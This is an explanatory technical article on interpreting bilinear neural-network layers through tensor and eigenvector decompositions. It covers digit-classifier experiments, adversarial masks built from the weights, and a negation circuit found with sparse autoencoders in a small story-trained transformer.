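# Tensor decompositions for interpreting bilinear and attention layers

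## Bilinear layers and attention scores written as tensors

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a tensor decomposition rewrites such an array as a combination of simpler pieces. Psychometricians and quantum physicists independently developed these methods long ago. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a trained network does from its internal parts, have recently applied them to the weights, the numbers that training fixes. This doesn't work for most layers, because no fixed tensor describes their computation exactly. A fixed tensor does describe a bilinear layer exactly, and most of the work on decomposing weights as tensors starts from this layer.

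### What a transformer computes

Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaMA-3-8B as its running example, a model with eight billion parameters whose token vectors have 4,096 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike its weights, change with every input. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score for each possible next token.

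A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads scores the current token against itself and every earlier token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of linearly transformed token vectors. An MLP layer processes each token separately. In its plain form, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. MLP layers typically hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so an account of the model that omits them leaves out most of it.

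To interpret activation vectors, interpretability researchers usually assume that a network represents a concept, such as negative sentiment, as a direction in the space of these vectors. They call such a concept a feature. The negative sentiment feature is strongly active in a text when the text's activation vector extends far in that direction.

A network can represent more features than its vectors have entries if the feature directions don't all have to be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this arrangement, called superposition, in small ReLU networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with five features in a plane, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours. This error is tolerable as long as only a few features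 are active at once. However, one direction per feature is a working assumption, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent work on interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than a line.

### Outer products and contraction

The order of a tensor is the number of its indices. The vector (1, 2) has order one, a matrix has order two, and a 2 × 2 × 2 block of eight numbers has order three.

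The outer product of two vectors multiplies every entry of the first by every entry of the second. For (1, 2) and (3, −1), the result is a matrix with rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Taking the outer product of this matrix with a third vector, say (1, 10), gives a tensor of order three whose two slices are the matrix itself and ten times the matrix.

Contraction pairs an index of one tensor with an index of the same length in another, multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. Contracting (1, 2) with (3, −1) gives 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1, which is their dot product. Contracting the matrix above with (1, 1) along its second index gives (2, 4), and contracting that with (1, 1) gives 6. Each contraction with a vector removes one index, so contracting a third-order tensor with two vectors leaves one vector. Such a tensor can represent a layer because contracting it twice with the input vector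 gives the output vector.

### The tensor of a bilinear layer

Most current language models use gated MLP layers. A gated layer computes D(σ(Lx) ⊙ Rx), where x is the input, L and R are input matrices, D is the output matrix, σ is a function, and ⊙ is the entrywise product. If σ is ReLU, the layer is a ReGLU. If σ is the Swish function, z · sigmoid(βz), the layer is a SwiGLU, which is common in today's models. Without σ, the layer is bilinear and computes D(Lx ⊙ Rx). A SwiGLU with β = 0 is also bilinear, because Swish is then z/2 and D can absorb the factor of one half. The hidden width of a bilinear layer is the number of products it forms, which equals the number of rows of L and of R.

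Leaving out σ hurts performance surprisingly little, at least in small models. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, cites experiments by Noam Shazeer on models with roughly 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU.

The step to a tensor is easiest to see with a single product. Let the row of L be (1, 2) and the row of R be (3, −1). For an input (x₁, x₂) the layer forms

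(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

The coefficients come from the outer product of the two rows, the matrix with entries 3, −1, 6 and −2. The −1 and the 6 both multiply x₁x₂, so they add up to 5. At the input (1, 1) the product is 6, matching the result of the two contractions.

With many products the algebra is the same. Hidden unit h forms (Σ_i L_hi x_i)(Σ_j R_hj x_j), which equals Σ_ij L_hi R_hj x_i x_j. Output k adds up the hidden units with weights D_kh. Collecting everything that multiplies x_i x_j gives

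y_k = Σ_ij B_kij x_i x_j, with B_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj.

The third-order tensor B represents the layer's entire computation exactly. Each hidden unit contributes one outer product of three vectors (a column of D, a row of L and a row of R), so the weights already give a CP decomposition of B, a sum of such products, though not necessarily a readable one. Sharkey derived the tensor for the two input matrices and kept the output matrix separate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues usually multiply D into the tensor, as above, in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

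B is too big to read entry by entry. Tarasov and colleagues calculate that if LLaMA-3-8B had bilinear layers, each would have a tensor with about 69 billion entries, compared with about 176 million in L, R and D together. The usual approach is to study one output direction at a time. Let u be a direction in the output space, such as the unembedding vector of a particular token. Contracting the output index of B with u gives a square matrix, Q_ij = Σ_k u_k B_kij, and the layer's output along u is exactly xᵀQx. Q is called the interaction matrix for u, and each of its entries gives the weight of one pair of input coordinates in that output. It can be computed without building B, because Q = Lᵀ diag(Dᵀu) R. Flattening B into a large matrix would also allow the use of standard methods, but *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) uses the contraction because u can be a direction that already has a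 meaning. The next step is usually to split Q into its eigenvectors.

### Why only the symmetric part counts

Any square matrix Q splits uniquely into a symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its transpose, xᵀAᵀx. But Aᵀ = −A, so xᵀAx equals its own negative and must be zero. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing when the same vector multiplies Q on both sides. In the small example, the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (6, −2) can be replaced by the one with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2) without changing the polynomial the layer computes.

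Pearce and colleagues therefore work with the symmetric part throughout. This is convenient because symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors. Also, two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors agree, even if their weights differ. For example, swapping a row of L with the matching row of R, or doubling one row and halving the other, changes the weights but not the function or the symmetrized tensor.

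Attention scores are also bilinear, but in the vectors of two different tokens. A head with query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K scores token x against token y as xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, up to a scaling constant and any terms for position. Since x and y differ, the antisymmetric part of W_QᵀW_K also affects the score. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) studies the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of trained heads separately.

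### Biases and lower-degree terms

A bilinear layer as defined so far is purely quadratic: x and −x give the same output. Many layers also add a constant vector, a bias, after each matrix multiplication. A standard trick brings biases into the same framework. Append a 1 to the input, and append the bias vectors a and b as extra columns to L and R. The extended matrices then give Lx + a and Rx + b, and multiplying out yields

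(Lx + a) ⊙ (Rx + b) = Lx ⊙ Rx + (b ⊙ Lx + a ⊙ Rx) + a ⊙ b.

Pearce and colleagues call the three groups the interaction, linear and constant terms. Fixing x₂ at 1 in the running example gives 3x₁² + 5x₁ − 2, which has one term of each degree. Adding one row and one column to the symmetric interaction matrix lets it represent any polynomial of degree two or less. The added row and column hold the linear coefficients, and the corner where they meet holds the constant.

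Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because dropping them did not hurt performance. The exception was a toy task in which the model had to compare a similarity with a learned threshold. They report that even when biases are available, training often produces quadratic patterns that don't use the added flexibility. The lack of linear terms matters less inside a transformer because the residual stream carries the input past the layer.

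### What an elementwise function breaks

None of this works for a layer with ReLU. Contracting a fixed tensor with copies of x always produces a polynomial in x. ReLU is zero for every negative input, and a polynomial that is zero on a half-line is zero everywhere, so no tensor of finite order reproduces ReLU exactly. Gated layers with a nonlinear σ have the same problem. Their three matrices fit into one array, as Tarasov and colleagues note, but the array only stores them, and contracting it with the input does not compute the layer. *TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire ordinary transformer as a tensor, but the tensor depends on the input, so each one describes a single run of the model.

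Sharkey's note from 2023 explains why this matters for features, and not just for algebra. He asks how a layer builds its output features from its input features, and treats the nonlinearity as a modifier. A ReLU layer computes Wx and then multiplies it entry by entry by a vector m(x) of ones and zeros, which switches some entries on and others off. Understanding the layer comes down to understanding m(x). But the general formula for m(x) is the layer's output divided by Wx, so one has to run the layer to find the vector that was supposed to explain it. In a bilinear layer the same role falls to Lx, which multiplies Rx entry by entry and is a linear function of the input. (The choice of L as modifier is arbitrary; R would do as well.)

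Sharkey calls the ReLU case circular, which is a bit strong, because the switch for an entry is on exactly when that entry of Wx is positive, and Wx is linear in x. But the threshold makes each feature's effect on the switch depend on the rest of the input. Suppose three input features contribute 2, −3 and 2 to one hidden unit. The first alone switches the unit on, the first and second together leave it off, and all three switch it on. In a bilinear layer, the modifier's entry is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the first feature contributes 2 regardless of the other features.

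Sharkey says that bilinear layers are only "additively pairwise" nonlinear, meaning that if the input is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, the output is the sum over all pairs of a_i a_j times a fixed vector that depends only on f_i and f_j. Thirty active features make 465 such pairs, counting each feature's pairing with itself, and one can study the pairs separately and add the results. He also showed how to write a one-layer transformer with both attention and bilinear MLP layers in the style of Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which had covered only transformers without MLP layers. He hoped that a modest set of building blocks might explain a huge number of features, so that nobody would have to list them all. That part of the note is openly speculative, assumes that people can make sense of large linear maps, and reports no experiments.

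### What the weights might show that a dataset cannot

The dominant approach today works from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder assigns each direction a strength, nearly always zero, and its decoder adds up the directions weighted by their strengths. For one small language model, Pearce and colleagues use dictionaries of 2,048 directions to describe vectors of 512 entries, and allow 30 directions to be active at a time. The directions often look meaningful, but finding them requires running the model on a large body of text, and the dictionary only lists which features are present, not how an MLP layer computes an output feature from its input features. Earlier work studied that computation with gradients or by training a more readable substitute for the layer,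 but both methods depend on the dataset and may go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

Given one dictionary of features for a bilinear layer's inputs and another for its outputs, we can contract the layer's tensor B with them along all three indices. Each entry of the resulting tensor gives how strongly two input features together drive one output feature. These strengths hold for any input, including kinds of text that researchers have not tested. Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's output by measuring how much of the weights an explanation leaves out, though they did not produce such a bound.

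The exact method has two limitations. It needs a model trained or retrained with bilinear layers, but deployed models use gated layers with a nonlinear σ. It also needs an output direction u to compute an interaction matrix. In deep models those directions usually come from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depends on a dataset. A shallow image classifier avoids the second limitation because its unembedding matrix supplies one output direction per class.

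## A digit classifier read through the eigenvectors of its weights

MNIST is a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and classifying them is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear classifiers on it to see how much they could learn from the weights alone. A first version of the experiments appeared in *Weight-based Decomposition*, a workshop paper from June 2024, and a fuller one at the ICLR conference in 2025. In both, they split each digit's interaction matrix into eigenvectors and displayed these as images.

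### Turning pairs of inputs into squares

In a real layer, an interaction matrix covers far too many pairs of inputs to read. Its eigenvectors get rid of the pairs. The smallest useful example is a layer that outputs the product x₁x₂. Its symmetric interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (1/2, 1/2), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/2. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−1/2, 1/2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1/2. With both vectors scaled to length one, the output is

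x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

For inputs that are either 0 or 1, this is an AND gate. When only x₁ is on, both terms have size 1/4 and cancel. When both inputs are on, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. An AND-like gate therefore appears as one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The negative term here only subtracts what the positive term adds when a single input is on, so its eigenvector is not a feature that counts against the output.

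If l and r are the rows of L and R for any hidden unit of a bilinear layer, the nonzero eigenvalues of the unit's symmetrised matrix are (l·r ± |l||r|)/2, where |l| is the length of l. One is positive and the other negative unless the rows are parallel. The rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) from the earlier example give about 4.04 and −3.04. The interaction matrix for a whole output sums the contributions of hundreds of such units, and its eigenvectors generally differ from those of any single unit.

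For a classifier, the output direction u is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to one digit, and Q is the symmetric interaction matrix for u. A standard numerical routine finds its eigenvalues λ_i and its orthogonal eigenvectors v_i, scaled to length one, so that Q = Σ λ_i v_i v_iᵀ. The digit's score is therefore

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (v_iᵀx)².

This is still the layer's exact output. Each term involves a single eigenvector, so we can inspect the terms separately and add them up. Keeping the k terms with the largest |λ_i| also gives the best rank-k approximation of Q, measured by the error in Q's entries, so |λ_i| is a natural way to rank the eigenvectors. But a large eigenvalue matters little in practice if real images rarely line up with its eigenvector.

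Replacing v_i with −v_i leaves the squared dot product unchanged, so the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and only λ_i determines whether its term raises or lowers the score. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. An input that overlaps mainly with either the positive or the negative entries gives a large square, but if it overlaps with both, the contributions cancel before squaring. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. In the simplest case, the vector (1, −1)/√2 from the example, the squared dot product is 1/2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and zero at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

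### The eigenvectors as images

In the main MNIST model, a linear embedding turns the 784 pixels of an image into a vector with 512 entries, a bilinear layer forms 512 products, and an unembedding matrix turns these into ten scores, one per digit. Each digit therefore has 512 eigenvectors. They lie in the embedding space, but can be mapped back to the pixels. If E is the embedding matrix, v is an eigenvector and p is the image, then vᵀEp = (Eᵀv)ᵀp, so Eᵀv gives one number per pixel. Pearce and colleagues show positive numbers in blue and negative ones in red.

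The digit 5 is the main example. Its largest positive eigenvalues are 0.14, 0.11 and 0.10, and its largest negative ones are −0.18, −0.16 and −0.13. The first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different positions, and resemble the striped filters used to detect edges. The next two respond to the bottom part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to describe. Most seem to detect signs that the image is another digit, such as a curve in the top right where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.

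Other digits show similar patterns. The first positive eigenvector for 2 matches the bottom of the digit, and the second one for 6 looks like an entire 6. For 4, the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude is negative (−0.22), and its eigenvector highlights a region that would turn a 4 into a 9 if filled in.

On Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing instead of digits, the top eigenvectors mostly act as local edge detectors, for example around the gap between trouser legs. An eigenvector with positive entries on the legs and negative entries in the gap gives a large square when the legs are bright and the gap is dark. When the whole area is bright, the square is small because the positive and negative contributions cancel before the sum is squared. *Weight-based Decomposition* also shows eigenvectors that concentrate on the necks and sleeves of shirts and coats.

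The same decomposition can explain individual decisions, and Pearce and colleagues worked through two of them. The first image is a badly drawn 5 that the model classifies correctly. Its positive terms are about equally large for 5, 6 and 8, so the negative terms determine the result. The strongest negative term for 5 is only −0.72, compared with −2.09 and −2.51 for the other two digits. The second image is a 2 that the model misclassifies as a 7. It has a rather straight top stroke and a steep diagonal, and the strongest positive term for 7 is 4.67, while the strongest one for the digit 2 is below 2. The eigenvectors for 2 respond to a curved top and a bottom line, and the image has only part of each.

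### How many eigenvectors the classifier needs

In the published spectra, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are clearly different from zero. To test whether the rest matter, the researchers deleted them and remeasured the accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, whose model had a width of 300, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered validation accuracy by less than one percentage point. The ten included eigenvectors with positive and negative eigenvalues. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors.

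Pearce and colleagues later repeated the test for widths between 30 and 1,000, with five training runs for each. Accuracy fell in a similar way at all these widths as they kept fewer eigenvectors. They report a loss of 0.01% when only "a handful" remain, which would be one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000. The workshop result is less striking but easier to use, because the workshop paper gives the number of eigenvectors kept.

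These tests are good evidence that the classifier depends on only a few directions, and they don't rely on anyone's interpretation of a picture. They don't show whether each of those directions means something by itself.

The researchers also compared models that differed only in their random starting point. If each run produced different eigenvectors, the images would reflect the run more than the task. The top eigenvectors of two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was higher for wider models. The researchers matched eigenvectors by rank, so a high similarity required the same order as well as similar directions.

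The workshop paper had used a more lenient test, which took the best match in another model for each positive eigenvector of a model of width 300. Other models of width 300 had matches of around 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit. Matches in a model of width 30 still reached 0.5 to 0.6, and with 784 pixels, two images that score in this range can look much alike.

Agreement weakens further down the ranking, and part of the reason may be mathematical. When two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors are also eigenvectors. When the eigenvalues are close, like the 0.11 and 0.10 for the digit 5, a small change in the weights can rotate the pair of eigenvectors by a large angle. Two models could then compute almost the same score and still have visibly different second and third eigenvectors.

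### Noise and weight decay

The images are only this clean if training includes regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. Without it, many eigenvectors have large values at the edges of the image, on pixels that are almost never on. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to a few unusual images. The pattern is useful to see because the model's test accuracy of 97.6% doesn't indicate overfitting.

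Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images removed most of these artefacts. The researchers trained five models with increasing amounts of noise, from none to a norm of 1. An average digit has a norm of about 0.3, so the strongest noise distorts the images heavily, though a person can still recognise the digits. In order of increasing noise, the models' test accuracies were 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. The eigenvectors looked more like digits as the noise increased.

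Other measures worked less well. Noise that turns scattered pixels black or white reduced both accuracy and readability, and smooth, patchy noise didn't fix the overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't fix it either, even at rates above one half. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels smeared the artefacts without removing them, and split some patterns into several eigenvectors at different positions.

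Weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, instead shrinks the long tail of small eigenvalues, so fewer eigenvectors are left to inspect. The later paper is inconsistent about whether noise does the same. In the main text, the researchers write that more noise leads to a spectrum of lower rank. But when they measured it in an appendix, they found that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it.

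The appendix is the better guide because it measures the effective number of eigenvalues. The measure is the square of the summed absolute values divided by the sum of the squares, which gives a soft count of the nonzero entries. For example, (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 3, and (1, 0.1, 0.1) scores about 1.4. The plot's scale runs up to 180 effective eigenvalues. The strong weight decay in the default training setup therefore probably contributes a good deal to the short spectra in the paper, and it would be wrong to attribute them to the bilinear layer alone.

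The two versions also differ on whether weight decay improves the images. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, weight decay removed fine-grained speckle from the eigenvectors. Noise between the layers had raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, but adding weight decay brought it back to the level of the unregularised model. In the later experiments, weight decay had no significant effect on the eigenvectors. Both results may be right, because the models and the type of noise were different.

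Being able to decompose a model exactly does not guarantee that its eigenvectors will be readable. In the workshop comparison, two models performed equally well and both could be decomposed exactly, but only the regularised one had readable eigenvectors.

### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

Nobody knows in advance what the right eigenvectors are for handwritten digits, but a public challenge from 2023 offered a task with a known answer. Participants received a network trained to sort MNIST images into two classes and had to work out the secret rule behind the labels. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) presented a confirmed solution. According to Pearce and colleagues, this solution combined several methods, took considerable insight, and needed both the original dataset and a hint.

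The rule labels an image "True" if it is very similar to a single target image of a 1 or to the target's negative, in which black and white are swapped, and "False" otherwise. The eigenvector method does not apply to the original network, which was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same rule and decomposed it. They used the difference between the "True" and "False" scores as the output direction, because only that difference affects the decision.

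One eigenvalue, 0.19, is much larger than the others they show, which are 0.02, −0.02 and −0.04. Its eigenvector looks like the target, and they report that it is sufficient for the task by itself. An image close to the target has a large positive dot product with this eigenvector, and an image close to the target's negative has a large negative one, so the square is large in both cases. The smaller eigenvectors sharpened the decision boundary in ways that fit the training data, and they disappeared under stronger regularisation. This is also the toy task that needed biases.

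This is the cleanest result in the image experiments, because there was a right answer and the decomposition produced it from the weights alone. But it can't be compared directly with the earlier solution, because the researchers chose an architecture that suits their method and the answer was already public. The rule is also almost exactly a squared dot product followed by a threshold, which is the only kind of rule a single eigenvector can express. A rule that depended on, say, the number of closed loops in a digit would have been a harder test.

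### Adversarial masks

If the eigenvectors describe what the model responds to, they should also show how to make it misclassify images. Pearce and colleagues built masks, fixed patterns added to any image to make the model classify it as a chosen digit. They computed the masks from the weights, with no training and without running the model.

Eigenvectors of different digits can overlap, so using one digit's eigenvector as the mask may also raise another digit's score. Suppose one digit has the eigenvector v₁ = (1, 0) and another has v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding v₁ to an image raises its dot product with v₁ by 1 and its dot product with v₂ by 0.6. Adding m₁ = (1, −0.75) instead still raises the dot product with v₁ by 1 but leaves the one with v₂ unchanged, because 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

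The pseudoinverse, which generalises the matrix inverse to matrices that aren't square, gives such patterns, or masks, for a whole set of eigenvectors. The researchers applied it to a set of ten top positive eigenvectors. Adding a mask to an image changes the image's dot product with that mask's eigenvector but not with the other nine. If an image has a dot product of 0.2 with the eigenvector, adding the mask at full strength raises this to 1.2, and that eigenvector's term in the score grows from 0.04λ to 1.44λ.

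In a model trained with noise, masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels randomly shuffled, averaged over the masks for the top three eigenvectors. The model also mistook more images for a 3. The shuffled masks are a sensible control because they contain the same pixel values, so the damage depends on the pattern and not just on how much the mask alters the image.

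The researchers regard the masks as evidence that the eigenvectors are causally important. The score is by definition a sum over eigenvectors, so they were already known to affect it. The experiment also shows that a change along one eigenvector is enough to make a digit outscore the other nine on real images. It is weaker evidence that people read the pictures correctly. The eigenvector behind the mask looks like a 3, but the mask does not, because the pseudoinverse removes whatever the eigenvector shares with the others.

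A second set of masks comes closer to testing the interpretation. In a model trained without regularisation, Pearce and colleagues saw eigenvectors with large values at the edges of the image and concluded that the model had overfitted to the edges. They then made masks by hand that changed only those outer pixels, which are active in fewer than 1% of the images. As they had predicted, these masks also caused more errors than random masks. The researchers relate this result to the theory that adversarial examples exploit features that predict the label in the training data but are easy to disturb.

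### How far to trust the pictures

Most of the evidence that the eigenvectors are interpretable comes from how they look. Neither version tests whether people who don't know the digit can describe an eigenvector or predict when it will be active. Resemblance to a digit is weak evidence on this dataset, because the average of all training images of a 6 also looks like a 6 but doesn't explain how any network recognises one. The choice of pictures also affects how interpretable the eigenvectors look. *Weight-based Decomposition* ranks the eigenvectors in its overview of digits by average activation instead of eigenvalue, and notes that this favours more complete-looking digits.

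An example from the same paper shows how the picture of a single eigenvector can mislead. The three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for 1 are all 4s, perhaps because a 4 contains a long vertical stroke. The top negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 doesn't, so the two terms probably cancel for 4s. The researchers expected this but did not measure it. If they are right, the positive eigenvector does not detect 1s on its own, because separating 1s from 4s also requires the negative one. The x₁x₂ example likewise depends on a positive and a negative term together.

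Decomposing one digit at a time also has a problem. The model picks the digit with the highest score, so adding the same matrix to all ten interaction matrices would generally change their eigenvectors without changing any decision. Weight decay tends to shrink such a shared part, so the effect may be small in these models. Still, only the differences between scores affect the classification, as the researchers recognised in the labelling task. To see why the model calls an image a 4 and not a 9, it would be better to decompose the difference between the two digits' interaction matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page about the work, that this is possible because the difference of two symmetric matrices is also symmetric. A singular value decomposition of the whole tensor can also find directions that several digits share.

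The most serious limitation is that eigenvectors for the same output have to be at right angles, even if the model's features are not. Suppose a digit's score is (v₁ᵀx)² + (v₂ᵀx)², where v₁ and v₂ are the two overlapping vectors from the mask example and represent the two strokes the model detects. The eigenvectors of this score point along v₁ + v₂, with eigenvalue 1.6, and along v₁ − v₂, with eigenvalue 0.4. The decomposition is exact, but each eigenvector mixes the two features. The first would look like both strokes together, and the second like one stroke in blue and the other in red.

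The digit 1 may show something like this, since the blue and red parts of its second positive eigenvector correspond to 1s that lean at different angles. *Weight-based Decomposition* predicts more mixing where inputs are sparse. It gives the example of MNIST digits that each fill only one quadrant of the image. A single eigenvector could then hold an unrelated pattern in each quadrant, because the patterns would never be active together. Text is sparse in this way, since any passage uses only a few of the words and concepts a model has learned. The paper concludes that analyzing language models would probably require combining eigenvectors with another method, such as a learned dictionary of features.

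## A negation circuit in a small language model

The digit classifier had ten output directions with known meanings, but a middle layer of a language model has no such list because later layers use most of its output. Pearce and colleagues instead took their output directions from sparse autoencoders and used them to find a small circuit inside a single MLP layer. When the current word is "not" and something bad has happened in the story, the circuit makes positive words such as "safe" more likely to come next.

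### A first attempt without autoencoders

*Weight-based Decomposition* had already tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Because the model has only one layer, the MLP's output goes straight to the unembedding matrix, so each token's unembedding vector can serve as an output direction.

The researchers could read some interactions directly from the weights. They looked for pairs of tokens that together predict a quotation mark. Each pair has an earlier token, whose information arrives through an attention head, and the current token. In one head, 99 of the 100 strongest pairs combined a speaking verb, such as "say" or "shout", with a comma or colon.

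The eigenvectors were harder to interpret. For the output "swim", they initially picked up grammatical patterns that fit any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average unembedding vector of nine other verbs. After that, one positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one responded to rain, puddles and baths. The strongest negative eigenvector made "swim" less likely in passages full of swimming words, which seems backwards. Other output tokens showed the same pattern. The researchers hypothesise that attention has already added a crude prediction to the residual stream, and that the MLP cancels it in favour of one that uses more context.

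The top positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which a verb can follow, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". The researchers computed the eigenvectors from the weights alone, but inferred their meanings from the passages that activated each one most.

### The model and its dictionaries

For the later paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters on TinyStories. Its token vectors have 512 entries, and each bilinear MLP layer has a hidden width of 2,048. Before training, the team cleaned the dataset, in which about 20% of the stories were exact duplicates, and built a lower-case vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens.

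The bilinear layers reduced performance only slightly at this size. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss (its average prediction error) of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a SwiGLU version. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical, at 1.337 and 1.336.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP inputs and outputs, using about 150 million tokens. These are the dictionaries from the example in the first section, with 2,048 directions, 30 of them active at a time. They are narrow by current standards, and the researchers chose this size for simplicity.

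### The tensor in terms of features

Each autoencoder feature has a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary, and an encoder vector, which measures its strength. Rewriting the layer's tensor B requires decoder vectors on the input side and encoder vectors on the output side.

Let f_b be the decoder vector of input feature b and z_b its strength, so that the layer's input x is approximately Σ_b z_b f_b. Let e_a be the encoder vector of output feature a. Substituting the sum for x in the layer's formula gives

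e_a · y ≈ Σ_bc G_abc z_b z_c, with G_abc = Σ_kij e_ak B_kij f_bi f_cj.

The entry G_abc is the weight with which input features b and c jointly drive output feature a. If b and c are the same feature, the entry is a self-interaction, the effect the feature has by itself. The autoencoder then keeps the 30 output features with the largest values and sets the others to zero.

The rewritten tensor has 2,048³ entries (about 8.6 billion), compared with 512³ (about 134 million) in the original tensor B. Its advantage is that each token uses very few of these entries. Each output feature has about 2.1 million possible pairs of input features, including pairs of a feature with itself, but when 30 features are active on a token, only 465 pairs contribute. The input features also have labels, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream.

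This step loses some of the exactness that makes bilinear layers useful. The autoencoder never reconstructs x perfectly, and the part it misses also interacts with the features and with itself. *Weight-based Decomposition* had listed as advantages of eigenvectors over sparse autoencoders that they don't depend on data or leave unexplained error terms. An analysis that uses autoencoder features has both problems. The model normalises each vector before the MLP layer. If this only rescales the vector, all interactions on a given token change by the same factor, so their relative strengths stay the same.

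### From "not" to "safe"

The circuit is in layer 4 and computes two output features, which Pearce and colleagues call not-good and not-bad after the phrases they help to produce. Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". Not-good makes positive words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely, and not-bad does the same for negative words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad". In a typical passage for not-good, Lily's mother tells her to stay away from a ladder because it is not safe. In a typical passage for not-bad, a bear is still clumsy but doesn't mind.

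The decoder vectors of the two features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they point in almost opposite directions. The model seems to have a single axis from "a good word comes next" to "a bad word comes next", and the autoencoder represents its two ends as separate features.

The researchers examined the 15 strongest interactions for not-good. Input features that make negative words more likely have strong positive interactions with features for negation tokens. Neither kind interacts strongly with itself, so not-good activates only when both are present, like an AND gate. The one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions has the opposite sign. All of these interactions are well outside the typical range for pairs of features, where interaction strengths have a standard deviation of 0.004.

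The paper first says that the blue squares in its figure are features that promote negative words, but in the discussion of the eigenvectors it calls the same squares a positive-sentiment feature. The first description must be right. The appendix lists the contributing features with labels such as "crashing and breaking", "dangerous actions", "nervous / worried" and "a bad turn", and only a few are positive. The first description also fits the ladder story, where a dangerous situation followed by "not" leads to "safe".

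The eigenvectors of the interaction matrix for not-good show how the gate works. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. Suppose that a negative-sentiment feature has a dot product of 0.4 with both of their eigenvectors, and that a negation feature has 0.4 with the positive eigenvector and −0.4 with the negative one. (These dot products are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.) The three relevant cases are:

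- The sentiment feature alone contributes 0.62 · 0.4² − 0.66 · 0.4², or about −0.01, because the two terms nearly cancel. The negation feature alone contributes the same.
- Together, they have dot products of 0.8 and 0, and contribute 0.62 · 0.8², or about 0.40.
- A positive-sentiment feature, with −0.4 on both eigenvectors, combines with the negation to give 0 and −0.8, and contributes −0.66 · 0.8², or about −0.42.

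This is the x₁x₂ example from the digit section, except that sentiment can be positive or negative. In the digit example, both inputs were either 0 or 1, so the negative term only cancelled unwanted contributions. Here it also handles good contexts, in which "not" should make a bad word more likely. If the encoder vectors of not-good and not-bad are as nearly opposite as the decoder vectors, the same two eigenvectors compute both features, with the signs of the eigenvalues reversed between the two features.

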